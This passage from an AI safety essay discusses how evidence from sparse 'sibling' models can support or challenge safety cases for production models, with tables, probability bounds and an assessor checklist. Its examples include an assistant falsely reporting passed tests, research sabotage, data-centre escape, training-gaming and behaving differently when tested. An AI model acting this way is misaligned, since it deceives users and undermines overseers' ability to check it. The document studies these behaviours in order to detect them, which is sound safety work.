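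Clymer and colleagues rate trustworthiness arguments based on interpretability as moderately strong at best, because the methods may miss some of a model's reasoning. They give the same rating to arguments based on how similar models generalise, because the analogy may not hold. Sibling evidence has both weaknesses, so it probably deserves no higher rating. On their scale, a moderately strong argument can reduce risk to an acceptable level only in combination with others of similar strength.

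### A sibling for one kind of behaviour

Gao and colleagues think that a bridged sibling trained only on a narrow set of tasks, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking, could be valuable for safety cases. However, their bridges connected only four-layer models.

Suppose a coding assistant runs a program's tests, reads the log and tells the user whether the tests passed. The developer ties a sparse sibling to the assistant using only test logs and the reports that follow them. In the sibling, researchers find a signal that marks a failed test and an attention head that carries the signal to the report. Part of the safety case could then look like this.

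1. Main claim: the assistant rarely reports success when a test has failed.
2. Narrower claim, by decomposition: its reports depend on a signal that marks failures anywhere in the log.
3. Replacement claim, by substitution: the sibling's reports depend on such a signal.
4. Side-claim: the assistant uses a matching signal in the same way.
5. Evidence for the replacement claim: tests of the circuit in the intact sibling.
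6. Evidence for the side-claim: edits that researchers carry across the bridges, and predictions about the assistant that they record in advance.

Narrow training requires another side-claim, that the logs cover the situations in which the assistant might mislead someone. Buhl and colleagues need a similar claim for their list of ways an AI research agent could cause unacceptable harm, such as sabotaging research or escaping from its data centre. They propose to support it by having experts help identify how things could go wrong.

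A safety case should also list its defeaters, which are doubts that would invalidate part of it if true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*.

| Defeater | What it challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The assistant reports success on logs that contain a failure |
| Undermining | The evidence | Pruning finds an equally small circuit for a nonsense task |
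| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Random edits change the assistant's reports as much as the translated signal does |

Small doubts about the parts of a safety case add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a seven-component fragment of the cyber template required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). The coding example requires that the explanation of the sibling is right, the bridges are accurate, the assistant uses the matching signal, and the tested logs resemble real ones. If the developer is 90% sure of each, and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 66% sure of all four. The method's inventors consider such totals useful mainly for comparing arguments.

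### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists need the same kind of side-claim when they draw conclusions about people from experiments on rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses a problem called the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, researchers seem to need to know how a substance acts in people before they can tell whether rats are a good guide, but if they already knew that, they wouldn't need to experiment on rats.

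Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives an abstract version of the problem. Suppose X causes Y in population A through Z. Researchers could test whether this also holds in population B by checking that X causes Z there and that Z causes Y. But those checks would show that X causes Y in B without the study of A. Similarly, a developer who traced the sibling's whole circuit in the production model would no longer need the sibling.

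*Models and mechanisms* sets out two conditions that any solution has to meet. It must justify the inference even though the two systems differ in ways that matter, and it must do so with limited information about the target. Steel's solution, comparative process tracing, compares only the stages where important differences are likely, preferably late stages through which any effect has to pass.

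Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. People exposed to them had more liver cancer, but many of these people also had hepatitis B, which causes it too, and a trial on people would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how each species processes the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, though faster in mice. At the second stage, mice neutralised the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. Later in the process, the poison caused the same type of mutation in living rats and in human cells in a dish. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better guide without tracing the whole process in people.

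Bridges let researchers make similar comparisons between models. Everything that influences the next token has to reach the residual stream at the last position, so every transformer has a late stage of the kind Steel wants. But this stage carries everything the model has computed, so a close match there doesn't show how the information got there. Researchers learn more by comparing a stage where the sibling's circuit confines the relevant information to one signal, such as the failure signal in the coding example.

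A safety case then needs two experiments on the production model. One is to add the translated signal and see whether the output changes, as Gao and colleagues did with quotation marks. If it does, the signal can affect the output, but the model may not normally rely on it. The other is to hold the signal at its average value while replacing a log of passed tests with one that contains a failure. If the assistant still reports the failure, the information reaches the output by another route, and this stage is not a bottleneck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that such backup routes are common and are known as the hydra effect.

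These two experiments take much less work than finding the whole circuit in the production model, so a developer can avoid the circularity. Training the bridges requires the production model's activations, but nobody has to understand them first.

Two models can still differ in important ways after passing both tests. Khosrowi separates differences in circumstances, in the strength of causes and in the basic mechanism. For the bracket-counting circuit, these are differences in how often long lists occur, how long a list has to be before the model fails, and whether the model averages at all. The experiments mainly test the mechanism, so the developer has to measure the other two in the production model.

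Khosrowi also doubts that comparative process tracing works well for predicting events that have not yet happened in the target. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and fallen ill, so researchers only had to identify the cause. Khosrowi directs this criticism at economists, who often prefer observational data about the target population. AI developers are in a better position because they can put a production model in many artificial situations and edit its activations. But the objection still applies to failures they can't trigger in tests, such as misbehaviour that occurs only in real use.

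According to *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology*, which examines research on statins, extrapolation is more reliable when researchers establish more directly that the mechanisms are similar. By this standard, shared training data supports the side-claim weakly, a calibrated similarity score supports it somewhat better, and an edit at the right stage is better still.

### What each conclusion needs

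| Conclusion | Evidence from the sibling | Evidence from the production model | Role in a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | One interesting circuit or failure | None | None; it guides testing |
| Warning | A failure in the intact sibling, preferably with several seeds and in a dense control | None at first; tests follow | A possible defeater |
| Mechanism | An explanation that passes its controls | Effects from both adding and blocking the matching signal, and successful predictions | Support for a claim |
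| Absence | A nearly complete explanation, in several siblings | Direct tests, and evidence that no other mechanism produces the failure | Minor support alongside other arguments |

Siblings are better suited to finding weaknesses in a safety case than to supporting one. When a failure in a sibling is a credible warning about the production model, the developer should test that model, restrict its use or show why the failure wouldn't carry over. The warning can therefore be useful well before anyone has shown that the two models share a mechanism.

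Outside critics could use sibling evidence to challenge a developer's safety case. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" against deployment, which regulators would weigh against the safety case as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. Barrett and colleagues more modestly recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters. These outsiders would need access to the sibling and its controls to do this well.

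A claim about mechanism also has to specify the level of description. In the coding example, "the assistant uses a failure signal" is easier to support than "the assistant averages the failure signal over the log", but only the second predicts that a single failure could go unreported in a long log.

### Why absence is the hardest to show

If researchers find no circuit for a failure in the sibling, there are at least four explanations besides its absence from the production model.

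- **Lower capability.** The failure may need an ability that the sibling lacks.
- **Sparsity.** The constraint may have removed a rare or complicated mechanism. If a dense control shows the failure and the sibling does not, this is the likely reason.
- **Another seed.** Suppose the mechanism forms in 30% of training runs. Three siblings would all lack it about a third of the time (0.7^3 ≈ 0.34), and it would take nine to reduce this to 4%. Few developers could afford to train nine sparse siblings.
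- **An incomplete explanation.** The circuit may be there, but nobody has recognised it. Even in the most readable weight-sparse model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested, most of the nonzero weights had no reliable explanation.

A tied sibling avoids some of the risk from seeds because it learns from the deployed model itself. But it is trained to match that model on average, so it can still miss rare behaviour.

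A developer can estimate how often its method misses failures by testing it on models with planted failures. Clymer and colleagues describe a test in which evaluators train one model to misbehave on a narrow set of inputs and another to behave well, and the developer has to tell them apart by examining their internals. To test siblings in a similar way, evaluators could plant failures in copies of a small dense model, tie a sibling to each copy, and ask researchers who have studied only the siblings what is wrong with each copy.

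Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the production model has a certain failure. If its method detects 80% of such failures and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 2%:

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 0.022

If the method detects only half of them, the chance is still about 5%. Szablewski and colleagues found that how easily researchers can detect a planted behaviour depends strongly on how it was planted, so the true detection rate could be lower than the test suggests. For severe failures, a developer should therefore treat a clean sibling as a small addition to direct tests and control measures.

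### Counting successful predictions

Suppose researchers in the coding example use the sibling's circuit to predict how the assistant will report on particular logs. They might predict that it will miss a failure followed by 500 passed tests but report a failure at the end of the log. They record each prediction before running the assistant.

If predictions of this kind fail at a rate p, the chance that n in a row will all hold is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

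p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Predictions | Upper bound if all hold | Upper bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 7.8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

These figures are illustrative, and they limit how often the predictions fail, not how often the assistant misleads users. If researchers used the sibling to predict 20 false reports and all 20 occurred, every prediction would be correct but the assistant would be unsafe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this kind of mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim among the field's four main types of failure.

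The bounds apply to the safety claim only if the tested cases resemble the cases the claim covers. Twenty correct predictions about test logs are weak evidence about whether the assistant would hide a security flaw. The cases also have to be independent. If 299 logs come from 20 templates, and predictions hold or fail for a whole template at once, there are effectively only 20 tests and the bound is 14%.

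This method cannot rule out rare failures. Showing that a prediction fails less than once in a million cases would take about 3 million successes in a row. Even a failure rate of at most 1% would allow up to 10,000 wrong predictions in a million reports.

A bound of 1% can still be useful where no single mistake does much harm. Buhl and colleagues base their safety case on the argument that effective research sabotage would take many bad actions. Suppose researchers have shown that bad actions themselves occur at most 1% of the time, and that sabotage takes at least 10 bad actions out of 100. If the actions are independent, the chance of sabotage is less than one in 10 million. But a model deliberately sabotaging research would coordinate its actions, so the calculation would not apply. Buhl and colleagues list coordination between separate runs as a possible defeater of their case.

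The strength of the evidence also depends on how surprising the predictions are. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for writing and assessing safety cases, requires evidence to distinguish a claim from its alternatives. If the simple rule "the assistant misses failures in long logs" gives the same 20 predictions, their success supports the rule as much as it supports the circuit.

Barrett and colleagues give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁, in support of a claim C:

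P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

Suppose a direct audit leaves the developer 60% confident in the claim, and the sibling yields a prediction that is certain to hold if the claim is true. If, after the audit, the developer thought the prediction 90% likely to hold, its success raises the developer's confidence in the claim to 67% (0.6 / 0.9). If the developer thought the prediction only 70% likely to hold, confidence rises to 86% (0.6 / 0.7). A sibling is therefore most useful for making predictions that nobody would have made from studying the production model alone.

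### How developers use evidence from related models

Developers already use evidence about one model in arguments about another, as Anthropic did in its 2026 risk report. In a safety case, Anthropic's appeal to experience with earlier models would be a substitution, which depends on the side-claim that the newer model doesn't differ from them in ways that matter. A sudden change with scale would defeat that side-claim.

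Evidence from a sibling needs a stronger justification than evidence from an earlier production model, because the sibling differs more from the current model in design and ability. Evidence from an earlier checkpoint of the current model needs less justification. The developer has to show that later training didn't change the behaviour in question, and account for any changes to instructions, tools and safeguards since the checkpoint was tested.

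Buhl and colleagues propose a different use for evidence from other models. Their argument depends on showing that a model is not avoiding certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. Among several kinds of evidence, they suggest studying models trained to avoid strategies in this way and using the results to argue that the production model is unlikely to do so. They say that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence on this point.

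Companies that build products on a frontier model face a similar problem. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots working near people. They conclude that such customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which the customers could include in their own safety cases, but that frontier developers don't currently provide one. If a developer provided one that used sibling evidence, customers would also need to know which inputs that evidence covers.

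### A checklist for assessors

Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, Barrett and Bloomfield's team accept that every safety case relies on simplifications that are strictly false, and they ask whether each one is true enough for the decision at hand. A sibling is one such simplification, and it may be true enough for choosing which tests to run but not for approving deployment.

1. **Scope.** Is the developer offering a hypothesis, a warning, a claim about mechanism or a claim of absence? Which version of the production model, which inputs and which safeguards does it cover?
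2. **Side-claim.** Where does the developer state that the two models are alike in the relevant respect, and what evidence from the production model supports this?
3. **Scale.** How large were the models in each experiment, and what can the production model do that the sibling can't?
4. **Explanation.** Did the explanation of the sibling beat a nonsense task and networks with random weights? Partly trained checkpoints, or copies with a single block randomised, can show where the result comes from.
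5. **Match.** What are the bridge errors and calibrated similarity scores on inputs relevant to the claim, including unusual ones?
6. **Interventions.** Did researchers both add and block the matching signal in the production model, and compare the effects with those of random edits? Did they make the same edits in a dense control?
7. **Predictions.** How many did researchers record in advance, how many were independent, and which ones failed? Could a simpler rule have made them?
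8. **Added value.** What does the sibling contribute that direct audits of the production model did not?
9. **Challenge.** Who outside the company looked for defeaters, and which ones remain unanswered?
10. **Understanding.** Can the person approving deployment explain where the sibling is known to be a poor guide? Barrett and Bloomfield's team would also have this person list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.
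11. **Expiry.** What changes would require a new sibling or new tests? Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should cover a system from early development until it goes out of service.

Some findings should lead an assessor to reject a claim, at least until the developer has new evidence.

| Finding | What it defeats |
|---|---|
| The production model shows the failure in any realistic test | A claim that the failure is absent |
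| The behaviour stays the same when researchers block the matching signal | A claim that the production model depends on that signal |
| Random edits have the same effect as translated ones | The use of those edits as evidence of a shared mechanism |
| A second sibling or set of bridges gives a different explanation | A claim about mechanism, unless both explanations make the same relevant predictions |
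| Predictions fail mostly on the inputs that matter for safety | The use of the overall success rate |
| The production model behaves differently when it represents a conversation as a test | Any extension of the test results to ordinary use |
| The failure needs an ability that the sibling lacks | Any inference from the sibling's good behaviour |
| The developer trained the production model further after fitting the bridges | Every claim that depends on the bridges, until researchers repeat the tests |
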